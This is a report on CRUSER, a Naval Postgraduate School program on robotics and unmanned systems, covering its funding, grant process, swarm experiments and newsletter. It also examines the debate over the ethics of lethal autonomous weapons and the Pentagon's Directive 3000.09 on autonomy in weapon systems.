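# CRUSER at the Naval Postgraduate School: seed funding, publications and ethics work on unmanned systems

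## What CRUSER is and what it publishes

The Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER) is a research and education program at the Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) in Monterey, California. The US Navy founded it in 2011. CRUSER gives small grants to the school's faculty for work on robots and autonomy, pays for students to travel to field tests, and runs workshops and technical meetings. It also has a "community of interest", a free membership list of people from the armed forces, government, universities and industry.

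The Naval Postgraduate School (NPS) is the Navy's graduate university, and most of its students are serving officers in mid-career. Its annual report for 2013 described its purpose as raising the "combat effectiveness" of naval officers (Naval Postgraduate School, 2013). It is small, with over 1,500 students in residence and 600 faculty, according to the NPS Foundation's *November 2025 News Roundup* (2025). Having serving officers as students is useful for a robotics program, since an officer who writes a thesis on an underwater drone may soon return to a ship that carries one.

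An unmanned system is a vehicle or robot with no person aboard. Military writers shorten the term to UxS, where the x stands for the medium in which the system operates. UAVs fly, UGVs drive on land, USVs sail on the water's surface and UUVs travel underwater. Unmanned systems vary in how much they do on their own. A person may steer one continuously by radio, or it may follow a route for hours and correct its own course.

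### Founding and purpose

*CRUSER Brings Together Robotics and Unmanned Systems at NPS* (Stein, 2011) says the Navy wanted unmanned systems for tasks that are too "dull, dirty or dangerous" for people. CRUSER was created because robotics research at NPS was scattered across many departments, so a group working on sensors for navigation might have no contact with colleagues across campus who were studying the ethics of robots in combat. Timothy Chung, CRUSER's first director of research and education, told Stein that nobody could build the parts of a robot in isolation and then "throw them together and expect them to work". He added that even meeting regularly for coffee would be more than the researchers were managing at the time.

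Robert Work, then Under Secretary of the Navy, the department's second-ranking civilian, authorized CRUSER in a memorandum of 1 February 2011. *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research FY16 Annual Report* (Englehorn, 2016) gives that date. (FY16 is the US government's fiscal year 2016, which ran from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2016.) Other CRUSER documents credit the authorization to the Secretary of the Navy, whose priorities on unmanned systems the program was meant to serve. Work remained interested in CRUSER. He attended its research fair in May 2012, and that year's annual report thanks him by name. Stein announced the public launch for 31 March 2011, with a new website and a monthly newsletter, at a research fair in the school's rose garden.

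Lyla Englehorn, a member of CRUSER's staff, compiled the annual reports for these years. The FY12 report, *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)* (Englehorn, 2012), lists four goals: to supply ideas for how the Navy might use unmanned systems, to provide an experimentation program to evaluate those ideas, to offer education in the subject to the whole Navy, and to give the Department of Defense a common forum. By FY16, the list began with a fifth goal, to "shape generations of naval officers", and the experimentation program's task had changed from "evaluate" ideas to "explore" them. The fifth goal has since become CRUSER's mission statement.

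CRUSER's motto is "From Technical to Ethical… From Concept Generation to Experimentation". The first half describes its scope, and the second describes the path an idea is supposed to take. The FY12 report's list of research topics reflects that scope, covering legal constraints and the trade-off between a machine's autonomy and the risk of its mission as well as logistics, training and acquisition. Carl Oros, then CRUSER's associate director, was still quoting the motto to Serpico (2020) in *Naval Postgraduate School Funds New Research in Robotics, Autonomous Systems*.

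### Management and money

NPS runs CRUSER as an ordinary research project with an unusually broad charter. A director leads a small staff and reports to the school's dean of research. An advisory committee of senior officers and warfare specialists on campus hears each year's plans, which also need the sponsor's approval. In FY12 the committee had four members, who covered undersea warfare, intelligence, mine warfare and field experimentation. By FY16 it had added the dean of research and representatives of the Marine Corps, Army and Air Force. The dean supervises the director, sits on the committee that picks the projects, and releases the annual report.

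Jeffrey Kline, a retired Navy captain, was CRUSER's first director. Raymond Buettner held the post by 2015. Brian Bingham became deputy director in 2016, after Chung had left for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The Naval Postgraduate School addressed the 2019 annual report to Bingham as director. Mara Orescanin was director in 2024, according to the school's *CRUSER Monthly Meeting*.

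The annual reports for FY15, FY16 and 2019 list two sponsors, the office of the Deputy Under Secretary of the Navy and the Office of Naval Research (ONR), which funds much of the Navy's science. By December 2020, Serpico was describing ONR alone as the funding sponsor.

In the FY12 report, published in November 2012, Englehorn printed a six-year "funding expectation" for CRUSER that rose to $5 million a year. The first two years were already over by then, and the other four were plans. Englehorn (2015), in *Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research FY15 Annual Report*, printed the same table with lower figures and marked only FY16 as "anticipated", so the figures for earlier years are probably what CRUSER received. The FY16 report gives that year's spending.

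| Fiscal year | Expected in the FY12 report | Figure in the FY15 or FY16 report |
|---|---|---|
| FY11 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| FY12 | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| FY13 | $3 million | $2.3 million |
| FY14 | $5 million | $4.5 million |
| FY15 | $5 million | $4.375 million |
| FY16 | $5 million | just over $4 million |

CRUSER received roughly $16.8 million over those six years, about a seventh less than the expected $19.6 million. Its funding never reached $5 million in a single year, although Englehorn calls FY14 the first year "at full funding". She expected FY17 funding to match FY16. Most of the money in FY15 and FY16 went to faculty as seed grants.

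### Members

More than 250 people joined CRUSER within thirty days of the website's launch. Membership passed 800 in September 2012 and 1,000 in February 2013, then grew to just over 2,500 by September 2015 and nearly 3,200 a year later. It has changed little since. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Welcome to CRUSER*, an earlier version of the home page online in April 2024, gave the figure as 2,966, and the current site describes the membership as "3,000 strong".

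The 2015 membership figure is weak evidence of the "relevance and reputation" that Englehorn says it demonstrates. Membership is free, and in 2011 it came with a newsletter, invitations to symposia and a chance to take part in experiments and concept workshops, according to sUAS News' *CRUSER* (2011). Attendance may be a better measure of how many members are active. Just over 200 members, fewer than one in ten, came to the main technical meeting in April 2015.

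### CRUSER News

The monthly newsletter accepted short pieces from academics, military organizations and companies. In a 2011 notice, sUAS News described it as a place for current research, new products and "discussions of semantics and ethics", and passed on an open invitation to contribute.

Number 14, which the Naval Postgraduate School (2012) published that April, is four pages long. The front page advertises the second annual research fair and CRUSER's first technical meeting, with sessions on underwater sensor networks and on defeating swarms of hostile drones. Inside, Chung's "Director's Corner" welcomes readers to the fair in a single paragraph. Emmanuel Goffi, a French Air Force captain, writes on the morality of lethal autonomous machines, and George Lucas, a professor of ethics at NPS, answers him on the facing page. A short notice covers common hardware and software interfaces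 for the Army's and Marine Corps' ground robots. On the last page, an Army officer describes soldiers testing prototypes at Fort Benning, Georgia, where an unmanned helicopter dropped supplies and ground vehicles went to fetch the pallets.

The "Student Corner" holds the abstract of a thesis by Lieutenant Michael Hurban, who designed three throttle controllers for an unmanned boat called the SeaFox and had tested two of them in Monterey Bay. The SeaFox pushes through the water at low speed and skims over it at high speed, and the abrupt change between the two makes a steady speed hard to hold. The issue closes with the "Librarian's Corner", which gives advice on searching Google Scholar for work on drones.

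An article's appearance in CRUSER News shows that the editors thought it worth printing, but not who paid for the work behind it. The school's Center for Autonomous Vehicle Research supported Hurban's thesis, and Goffi was a doctoral candidate in Paris arguing for an opinion. Other issues did include work by CRUSER grantees. Peter Guest wrote about quadrotors and the Arctic Ocean in the Naval Postgraduate School's *CRUSER News / Issue 59 / January 2016* (2016), in a year when he held a CRUSER grant to take atmospheric measurements from quadrotors at sea. Readers can tell which articles came from grantees only by checking the lists of awards in the annual reports.

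The format barely changed. The Naval Postgraduate School's *CRUSER News / Issue 49 / March 2015* (2015) and number 59 both still have the student and librarian corners. Counting back monthly from number 14 puts number 1 in March 2011, the month of the launch, and number 59 also fits an unbroken monthly run.

The end date is less clear, but CRUSER News most likely stopped in 2016 or soon after. The archive record for the Naval Postgraduate School's *CRUSER News / Issue 21 / November 2012* (2012) dates the series 2011–2016. In December 2016, Englehorn still listed newsletter production among the year's activities, but she no longer called it "monthly" as she had a year before. On CRUSER's present website, the menu above the Naval Postgraduate School's *Tech Talks* lists events, research and resources but no newsletter.

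### The annual reports

The annual reports are more detailed. The 189-page report for FY15 opens with the program's goals, management and year-by-year history, then summarizes each funded project in one or more pages and names a researcher to contact. Sections on courses, student theses, workshops and outreach follow. The appendices list publications, supported theses and members, and include the text of the call for proposals. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Past Research Projects* offers reports from FY11 to 2022, though the 2020 report must be requested by e-mail. A wider archive series, the school's *CRUSER Reports*, holds 122 items, including workshop records and event notices.

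These are the program's own accounts of its work. CRUSER's staff compile them from event reports and project summaries, the director reviews them, and the readers include the sponsors who decide the next year's funding. They are good evidence of what CRUSER funded and when it held meetings, but weaker evidence of results, partly because of timing. The FY15 summaries stop at 30 September 2015, when, by Englehorn's account, some projects were still under way and a few had yet to begin. A year later, the entry on radio relays that troops could fire from a launcher describes a prototype and launch experiments planned for the following two months.

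The reports also contain small discrepancies. The FY15 text gives the number of funded projects as 38, but the table beneath it has 36 entries. In 2012 Englehorn wrote that three concepts from that spring's technical meeting would go on to field experiments in FY13. In her 2015 history of the program she gives the number as two and doesn't mention what became of the third. Neither discrepancy matters much, but the second shows where the reports are weakest. Ideas that CRUSER dropped tend to disappear from them, and nobody outside the program has checked the ones it calls successes.

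### CRUSER in 2025 and 2026

CRUSER still exists. The Naval Postgraduate School's *About the Consortium for Robotics and Unmanned Systems Education and Research (CRUSER)*, online in April 2026, names a single department of ONR, Code 32, as the source of CRUSER's funds and describes the same cycle of workshop, prototype and field test, now spread over two years. The school also claims there that over 13 years CRUSER researchers "submitted 45 patents and delivered 100 UAV solutions to the fleet".

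The claim is hard to assess. Thirteen years from the founding is 2024, so the sentence was probably already out of date. "Submitted" suggests patent applications, some of which an examiner may have refused. A "UAV solution" could be an aircraft, software or a modification to something the fleet already had. The school gives neither a definition nor a list, and what CRUSER delivered to the fleet is not well documented. Claims in the older reports are easier to check. Englehorn credited CRUSER projects in FY15 with flight-safety methods that led to NPS flying what she called the world's first autonomous swarm of 50 aircraft, an event that others can confirm or dispute. CRUSER's academic output is well documented, with more than twenty pages of the same report listing publications and theses.

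The public archive has no annual reports after 2022. Lists of awards continue through 2024, when the Naval Postgraduate School's *Current Funded Projects* lists 16 projects but gives no sums. The last yearly total for the program is for FY16. School-wide reports that broke down sponsored spending by department and center ended with 2020, and the Naval Postgraduate School planned to resume them in 2026. It is therefore unclear whether CRUSER's budget has grown or shrunk since Orescanin became director.

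CRUSER now shares its field with more organizations than it used to. In July 2026 the NPS Foundation listed it among the school's organizations for artificial intelligence and autonomy, along with a Consortium for Intelligent Systems Education and Research and several task forces and innovation teams. That summer, nine NPS students worked with operators and companies at a large multinational exercise off Hawaii, where another NPS group, CAMRE, and its partners launched and recovered the unmanned boats, the Naval Postgraduate School reported. The Navy also established a center on 24 September 2026 to speed the development and use of robots across the maritime domain, as reported in Seapower's *U.S. Navy Establishes Robotic and Autonomous Systems Warfighting Development Center* (2026).

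## How CRUSER chooses and funds research

CRUSER organizes much of its work into "innovation threads". A thread is a cycle on a single theme that starts with a workshop, usually in September, and ends with field tests one to two years later. In between, CRUSER's leaders pick the ideas they think worth pursuing, researchers present ways of developing them at a technical meeting, and some of those researchers receive small grants. A new thread starts every year, so several overlap. Englehorn wrote that by the end of FY16, CRUSER had finished four threads, was developing a fifth and had just begun a sixth.

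### The steps of a thread

The warfare innovation workshop lasts about four days. Student officers from NPS work in small teams with officers from the fleet and young engineers from Navy laboratories, universities and companies. Nearly 50 people attended in September 2012, when the theme was undersea warfare. After a morning of briefings on the scenario and innovation methods, six teams spent two and a half days devising ways to counter an enemy trying to keep the US Navy out of an area. Each team presented its best ideas in a 25-minute briefing. By 2016 attendance had risen to just over 90.

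CRUSER's leaders then sort the results. According to Englehorn, the tests they meant to apply in 2012 included how mature the technology was, whether the parts would work together, whether the idea would scale up and whether anyone could demonstrate it. The concepts they chose fell into seven groups. One was an undersea "garage" where drones could dock and recharge. Another covered ways to stop a ship without sinking it, such as fouling its condensers.

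Researchers then went to the Technical Continuum (TechCon), usually held in April, to propose laboratory or field work on the chosen concepts. Few ideas led to funded experiments. The workshops for the undersea thread produced more than 40 concepts, and CRUSER paid for experiments on four of the presentations at the 2013 TechCon, according to Englehorn's history of the program.

Many of the field tests take place at Camp Roberts, a military site about an hour's drive south of Monterey. NPS runs regular experiments there under the Joint Interagency Field Experimentation (JIFX) program, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense sponsors. JIFX is a separate program that partners with CRUSER, though in FY16 Raymond Buettner directed both CRUSER and the school's field experimentation. Researchers who need water or ice test elsewhere. In February 2015, for example, a team took underwater vehicles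 to a frozen lake in British Columbia to practice navigating under the ice without GPS.

The garage idea was still receiving grants in FY15 and FY16, after its thread had ended, as a "robotic outpost" for underwater vehicles. *TechCon*, a Naval Postgraduate School history of the meetings posted on CRUSER's website, describes the ship-stopping idea in 2013 as a gel that would harden inside a ship's heat exchangers. The topic raised legal and ethical questions as well as chemical ones. No project on it appears among the grants for FY15 or FY16.

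### The first thread and the aerial swarm

The first full thread began with the September 2011 workshop, attended by three teams of students and young engineers and one team of more experienced faculty and engineers. CRUSER's leaders drew five areas from the teams' ideas: surveillance and reconnaissance, countering enemy drones, protecting information, managing data, and "non-kinetic strike" (attacking without projectiles or explosives). The first TechCon, in May 2012, included eleven presentations, and CRUSER picked three of the projects for field tests in FY13.

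One of the three was MISSION, a network of underwater sensors that communicate by sound, which NPS was developing with the National University of Singapore. Strong tides, shipping noise and snapping shrimp make communication by sound difficult in the Singapore Strait. In a preliminary trial there, two modems communicated over 1,000 meters, and the researchers planned a network of ten for October 2012.

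Digital Semaphore was a way for ships to signal by displaying QR codes to each other's cameras, without using radio that an enemy might intercept. Laboratory tests showed that a camera needs at least six by six pixels for each small square of the code, so range depends heavily on the lens and sensor. The researchers borrowed a high-resolution camera because NPS did not own one. Don Brutzman, who presented the idea in 2012, still had a CRUSER grant for optical signaling in FY15 and planned to run short-range tests in a campus building next.

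Events did not follow the thread's sequence neatly. CRUSER's FY12 grant proposals were due at the beginning of August 2011, more than a month before the workshop. MISSION, which won one of those grants, built on Seaweb, an acoustic network older than CRUSER, and was added to the thread rather than developed through it. Englehorn credits the workshop's participants with Digital Semaphore, but a project on reading QR codes also appears among the grants from the August round. Either the idea was already circulating on campus or that proposal came in late.

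Aerial Combat Swarms has the best-documented history of the three. Timothy Chung spoke at the 2012 TechCon about using a swarm of "aerial battle bots" to defeat a mass of hostile drones. His laboratory aimed to stage a live contest between two 50-aircraft swarms by 2015. For FY13, it planned to lay the groundwork for a national competition with three military research agencies.

In 2015, Chung's team flew 12 aircraft at once in February, 20 on 15 May, 30 on 16 July and 50 in the last week of August. The aircraft were Styrofoam flying wings with hobby-grade components, and each cost less than $1,000 in parts, without cameras or other sensors. An autopilot steered each one between waypoints, and a second computer exchanged messages with the other aircraft and the ground.

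In the flights of 20 and 30 aircraft, each aircraft flew itself after launch to an assigned place in one of two vertical stacks. The team then split the aircraft into two groups and ordered each to play follow-the-leader. The aircraft chose a leader for each group by comparing altitudes. The leaders flew a programmed course, and the others, which had not been given the route, followed by tracking the positions that all the aircraft broadcast. When the team ordered the aircraft to land, each did so on its own. The aircraft worked out how to carry out each stage once people had started it. Englehorn doesn't say how many operators any of these flights had, so her account doesn't show how many aircraft one person can supervise.

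Much of the difficulty was in preparing and launching the aircraft. The batteries lasted less than an hour, and the last aircraft had to be in the air before the first came down. The team therefore had to launch an aircraft at least every two minutes to fly 30, or about every 70 seconds to fly 50. Over some months, they cut preparation time per aircraft from 20 or 30 minutes to just over five, and the time between launches from five minutes or more to just over one.

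The August flight met half of the 2012 goal, since fifty aircraft flew but Englehorn reports no opposing fifty. Chung left NPS the following spring, and none of the FY16 grants was for flying larger swarms. Under two of those grants, Isaac Kaminer studied how to defend a valuable ship against a swarm attack, and Preetha Thulasiraman studied how to secure a swarm's messages, because swarm research at NPS and elsewhere had neglected basic communications security.

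Thulasiraman's team tried five methods of encrypting and authenticating messages on the small computer that each NPS aircraft carried. With two of the methods, each computer in a 50-aircraft swarm would spend all its time on encryption and still fall behind. Two others might cope with average traffic but would leave little capacity for anything else. The fastest, ChaCha20-Poly1305, handled an average message in under 0.08 milliseconds, about 17 times faster than the next fastest method with keys of the same length. ChaCha20-Poly1305 was suitable for the school's unclassified flights, but the other four are forms of AES, the standard the National Security Agency has approved for secret material. A combat swarm would therefore need either more computing power or less encrypted traffic.

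### The rules for seed grants

CRUSER's Seed Research Program gives grants to projects led by NPS faculty, and outsiders can take part as partners. CRUSER's FY12 report includes the call for proposals for FY13, and the FY16 report includes a similar call for FY16. For FY13, CRUSER offered $75,000 to $125,000 for eleven months. For FY16, it offered up to $150,000 for a year and ran separate tracks for research and education. Applicants submitted a proposal of a few pages with a budget. The dean of research chaired the review panel for FY13 and co-chaired it with CRUSER's director for FY16. Members of the program's coordinating group who applied could not sit on the panel.

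Both calls list student involvement as the first criterion. CRUSER also favored work across disciplines, partnerships with Navy laboratories, money from other sponsors, and new areas of research where a small grant might attract larger ones. Applicants had to fit their work into one of the set categories, which included "Social, Cultural, Political, Ethical and Legal". The calls give no weights for the criteria, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

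A connection to an innovation thread helped a proposal but was not required. The FY16 call listed topics from the September 2014 workshop, including seafloor charging mats and "marsupial robotics", but also invited proposals on any kind of robot. A concept from that workshop could be presented at TechCon in April 2015, submitted as a proposal by August and funded in October, about a year after the workshop.

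Winners took on duties as well. They had to attend monthly meetings, give talks and write an article for CRUSER News.

| Fiscal year | Proposals | Amount requested | Projects funded | Amount granted | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY12 | 19 | over $1.9 million | 8 | $400,000 | $50,000 |
| FY15 | 43 | over $4.7 million | 36 or 38 | $3.3 million | about $90,000 |
| FY16 | 42 | over $4.7 million | 31 | $2.77 million | about $89,000 |

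The grants became easier to win as CRUSER's budget grew. Fewer than half the proposals succeeded in FY12, compared with about three-quarters in FY16. The average grant in FY12 was well below the $75,000 minimum CRUSER had advertised, so at least some winners received less than that. In later years the panel turned down few proposals, and it may have found it harder to decide how much to give each project than which ones to fund.

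TechCon was a minor route to a grant. Researchers presented 19 proposals worth $2.2 million at the 2014 meeting, and CRUSER funded six of them for $715,000, about a fifth of the FY15 total. The innovation thread therefore describes CRUSER's event planning better than its grant spending.

"Seed" is also a loose description, since at least ten of the 31 FY16 projects continued work that CRUSER had funded the year before under the same or nearly the same title. A project on wireless drone charging had reached its third phase. Other sponsors did join some projects. The Office of Naval Research roughly matched CRUSER's money for MISSION, and Singapore's defense ministry paid for the Singaporean side.

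Annual funding could disrupt research that required sea trials. Kevin Smith's team wanted to help underwater vehicles find their position by timing sound signals from robots on the surface. In trials in Monterey Bay in August 2015, after a vehicle had navigated alone for an hour, its estimated position was off by 500 meters or more. The team's best method reduced the error to about 8 meters. For FY16 the researchers bought new modems and planned further trials, but budget and procedural problems delayed the money until well into the year. They ran one sea test, which produced no useful data, and arranged to try again in January 2017 with support from a different project.

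### What students get

Students benefit from faculty projects and a separate travel fund. CRUSER paid for 65 student trips in FY15 and 34 in FY16. Some students went to JIFX or to Navy laboratories, and in July 2015 three officers took turns at a NASA undersea mission off Key Largo, Florida. Each traveler had to report at a monthly meeting.

For many students, the main product is a thesis. Ensign Rebecca King used a six-node MISSION network in a small campus lake to locate a moving vehicle, and Pascal Gagnon, a Canadian officer, used the same lake to study how underwater clocks can synchronize by sound. In 2016, Marine Corps Major Thomas Kline was building the launcher-fired radio relays for one of the FY16 grants. He printed their casings in the RoboDojo, a campus workshop with 3D printers that CRUSER helps fund. CRUSER projects also hosted 26 younger students as interns in FY15, six of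 whom worked with Chung on the swarm.

Englehorn counts just over 40 individual theses and six group projects that CRUSER supported in FY15, and 22 theses and four group projects in FY16. Support can mean little more than advice, since the annual lists cover students whom members of the community of interest "mentored". The FY12 list also includes Hurban's SeaFox thesis, which another NPS center supported. The lists are therefore a poor measure of what CRUSER's grants produced, though they do show how much student work on robots its members were involved in.

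### TechCon's rise and end

The first TechCon shared its program with an international mine warfare symposium in Monterey. Foreign visitors were welcome, and the speakers included a Norwegian defense researcher. TechCon later became more of a campus event. In 2014, 2015 and 2016, CRUSER put up a tent at NPS, where faculty and students reported results and proposed new work.

Each year's topics came largely from the previous workshop. The 2018 topics were autonomy in operations and logistics, human-machine teaming, and how organizations change to adopt new technology. Human-machine teaming means people and partly autonomous machines dividing a task and adjusting to each other. Its appearance as a theme shows that CRUSER's leaders thought it worth pursuing, but not that they funded research on it.

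In 2019, after the Secretary of the Navy had asked NPS to work more closely with industry, CRUSER instead held a single-day meeting made up mostly of panels. One panel brought together "government innovators", another had speakers from five companies, including the drone maker AeroVironment and the telecommunications company AT&T, and a third consisted of NPS researchers. The schedule had no session for proposing projects, so TechCon was already no longer part of the innovation thread. NPS lists no TechCon after 2019 and none planned.

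CRUSER could drop the meeting without stopping the grants because other parts of the program already served the same purposes. CRUSER had invited members to develop the chosen concepts at TechCon after the 2012 workshop, but after the 2015 and 2016 workshops it invited them to respond to the next call for proposals. Grantees also reported at the monthly meetings, which people elsewhere could join by phone or video and which were still running in 2024. However, CRUSER lost an occasion for researchers to hear each other's proposals before the panel chose among them.

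### What CRUSER has funded

Sorted by title, the projects of three years fall into these groups. The FY15 column uses the 36 projects that Englehorn lists by name.

| Main subject | FY12 | FY15 | FY16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications and networks | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Sensing and measuring the environment | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Vehicles, navigation, power and cargo delivery | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Courses, workshops and teaching tools | 0 | 9 | 7 |
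| Tactics, command, cost and analysis | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| Ethics, law and policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 36 | 31 |

Titles are a rough guide, and another reader would classify some projects differently. The FY15 project "Phase III Interim Flight Clearance" might count as policy, because a flight clearance is official permission to fly. Another FY15 title, on the Navy's part in humanitarian logistics, does not mention robots. Such changes would not alter the overall finding that CRUSER mostly funded engineering, environmental measurement and teaching.

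Later years are harder to compare. NPS was still announcing new awards in December 2020, but its list of projects for 2024 was about half as long as its FY16 list.

Ethics, law and policy account for three of the 75 projects in the table. Brutzman led two of them, in FY12 and FY16, both on building ethical limits into a robot's orders. The third, an FY15 grant, paid for an international conference on just war theory, the branch of ethics that deals with when and how to fight. No year had more than one such project, even as the program grew. CRUSER had invited these proposals from the start, but Englehorn lists only funded projects, so it is unclear whether few people applied or few applicants succeeded.

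The grants also don't include everything CRUSER spent on ethics. Its FY13 budget plan set aside $62,000 for a symposium on the social, cultural and ethical aspects of unmanned systems, which was more than the average research grant the year before.

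## The debate over lethal autonomy in CRUSER News and at CRUSER events

CRUSER paid for little research on ethics, but the subject kept coming up in its newsletter and at its events. The fullest exchange is in the April 2012 issue of CRUSER News, where the French Air Force captain Emmanuel Goffi and the NPS ethics professor George Lucas discussed whether a machine that can kill must also be able to make moral judgments, and both thought it need not.

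### Technical and moral autonomy

In the Naval Postgraduate School newsletter, Goffi argued that people were confusing two senses of "autonomy". Technical autonomy, which comes in degrees, is a machine's ability to carry out a task without continuous human oversight. Moral autonomy is the capacity to form one's own moral judgments and act on them. Goffi expected robots to keep gaining technical autonomy but thought it was a mistake to ask for moral autonomy from them.

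Goffi gave two reasons. The first is that a robot running on programmed rules stays partly under the control of the people who wrote them. The second is that moral behavior takes more than applying rules. Drawing on the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, he described moral behavior as learning what is good and bad and then acting with good intentions, and he held that machines have neither intentions nor self-awareness. The point about rules is weak, since people also get many of their rules from others. The point about intentions is stronger, though Goffi asserts it more than he argues for it.

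Lucas agreed with Goffi and turned the distinction into advice for engineers. His argument runs as follows:

1. A machine can work without constant oversight and make no moral judgments. A cruise missile and Lucas's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, both deal with obstacles and unforeseen circumstances largely on their own.
2. Neither machine chooses its mission. The missile does not pick a new target on the way or object to the one it has, and the Roomba does not consider whether to shoot an intruder.
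3. The armed forces neither need nor want machines that do such things. "Finite state" machines, which move between a fixed set of conditions by fixed rules, are enough for missions that people have scripted closely in advance.
4. Strict compliance with the law of armed conflict, the international rules on whom and what armed forces may attack and how, is "a far simpler domain of behavior to engineer" than ethics.
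5. Designers should therefore aim for machines that are safe, reliable and lawful, and stop describing them as ethical.

Lucas's conclusion does not depend on Goffi's view of machine minds. Even if a missile could make moral judgments, a navy might prefer one that did not. Lucas adds the legal standard himself, as Goffi never mentions the law of armed conflict.

### Arkin and the critics

Lucas contrasted his view with those of two computer scientists. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech expected that armed robots would eventually obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do. As Goffi summarized Arkin's reasoning, robots have no feelings, so they can act rationally on their programmed rules. In a CRUSER-sponsored lecture at NPS in August 2011, Arkin had described his "ethical governor", software meant to stop a robot from making unlawful attacks.

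In *Teaching U.S. military robots right from wrong*, Arkin told Cochrane, "You don't have to encode everything in the laws of war." He said programmers need to cover only the situations that a particular robot is likely to meet. For everything else, he proposed a "closed world assumption", under which the robot does not shoot at anything it cannot identify.

Lucas wanted something similar, a machine with a narrow mission and built-in legal rules, and much of their disagreement is about whether to call the result ethics. But Arkin's robot would apply the rules itself at the moment of attack, whereas Lucas wanted people to settle the mission beforehand. Arkin's default also helps only when the robot detects that it cannot identify something, not when it misidentifies something with high confidence.

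Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield took the opposite view. By Lucas's account, Sharkey warned that increasingly complex autonomy software would behave unstably and unpredictably, with probably disastrous results for its operators. He co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to press for international regulation. Lucas replied that critics were imagining the Terminator or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This does not answer Sharkey's objection, which is about reliability and would apply whether or not anyone called the machine moral.

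In March 2015 CRUSER sponsored a talk at NPS called "When Robots Rule the Waves" by another of the committee's founders, Rob Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia. Sparrow (2015), in *CRUSER Colloquium (archived)*, observed that philosophers had written a good deal about flying drones but little about robots at sea, where war has its own rules. He asked whether an armed underwater robot counts as a vessel or a weapon, how other ships could keep their freedom of navigation around such robots, and what obligations using them would create toward people lost at sea. A warship that sinks another should help the survivors if it can, but a small robot may be unable to. Sparrow also doubted that the robots could meet the law's requirements on choosing targets and limiting civilian harm. He thought several of these problems would rule out some uses for the foreseeable future.

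### Weak points in Lucas's argument

Legal compliance is easy to engineer only if people have already made the difficult judgments. The rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters and military objects from civilians and their property. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it is likely to cause would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Both rules take judgment, and proportionality involves weighing harm against advantage when the two have no common unit. Lucas dismissed as needless the critics' fear of a robot in Afghanistan that could not tell an insurgent from a local shepherd without human supervision, but the rule of distinction requires an attacker to tell them apart.

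A cruise missile avoids the problem because planners choose the target and weigh the likely harm before launch. Lucas compared his lawful machines to soldiers, who also carry out missions within legal limits. But soldiers must refuse a plainly unlawful order, and Lucas did not want a missile that could object to its target. People therefore have to raise any objection before launch, based on what they know then.

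Even a closely scripted weapon can attack a target that no person picked. The Harpy, an Israeli drone in use since the early 1990s, finds and attacks enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites it as an example of a weapon that was arguably autonomous long before the present debate. The Harpy's task is narrow and its rules could be simple, but no operator needs to choose the particular radar it hits.

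Lucas's argument is harder still to sustain for systems that learn from data, because their designers cannot specify in advance every condition the machine may enter. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that can circle an area before it attacks and can reportedly use AI to find, choose and strike targets without contact with an operator. Lucas's claim that the armed forces do not want such a weapon now looks wrong, at least outside the United States, although he could say that he never recommended one.

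Lucas also dismissed the worry that nobody would answer for a wrongful death. His reasoning partly supports him, because a machine that cannot make moral judgments cannot take the blame, so people must, but it does not settle which people. Just Security describes a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and the drones search for them one by one. If the drones then attack unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible. The programmers knew nothing about this battle, and everyone involved may have taken reasonable care.

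### Directive 3000.09

Lucas closed by writing that a Pentagon policy on unmanned systems was in its final drafts. He predicted that it would allow lethal force only on semi-autonomous machines, which would follow set scripts and be overseen by human operators. Fully autonomous machines would carry non-lethal weapons at most, rely mainly on evasion for protection, and not identify targets independently.

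The Department of Defense issued the policy seven months later as Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, and an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Lucas's cruise missile is semi-autonomous under these definitions because planners choose its target. Lucas's other example, a Roomba, is given a room and finds the dirt itself, so a weapon that worked the same way would be autonomous.

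Lucas was right about the default rules, which let semi-autonomous weapons use lethal force and autonomous ones use non-lethal means, such as electronic attack against equipment. But the Pentagon also let human-supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the weapons did not select humans as targets. Lucas may have counted such defenses as semi-autonomous, because his use of the term stressed scripts and oversight.

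His larger mistake was to expect a prohibition. Other autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, could go ahead if two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved them before formal development and again before use. The policy required every weapon to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". The US delegation to the United Nations said in 2016 that this wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon is used. The Pentagon did not require a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in its policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

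The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive in January 2023. In the table below, "ordinary" means the usual procedures for buying weapons, and "senior" means extra approvals by top officials.

| Use of the weapon | Approval under the 2012 directive | Approval under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking targets an operator has selected | Ordinary | Ordinary |
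| Supervised autonomous defense of crewed ships and bases | Ordinary, except for targeting people | Ordinary, against equipment only |
| Supervised autonomous defense of deployed unmanned vehicles | Senior | Ordinary, against equipment only |
| Autonomous non-lethal attack on equipment, such as jamming | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Any other autonomous weapon | Senior | Senior |

The change matters to the Navy because its unmanned boats may now carry supervised autonomous defenses without senior approval. The Pentagon also dropped a 2012 rule that barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing its own targets if it lost contact with its operator. A weapon designed to do that would still usually need senior review, because it would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon.

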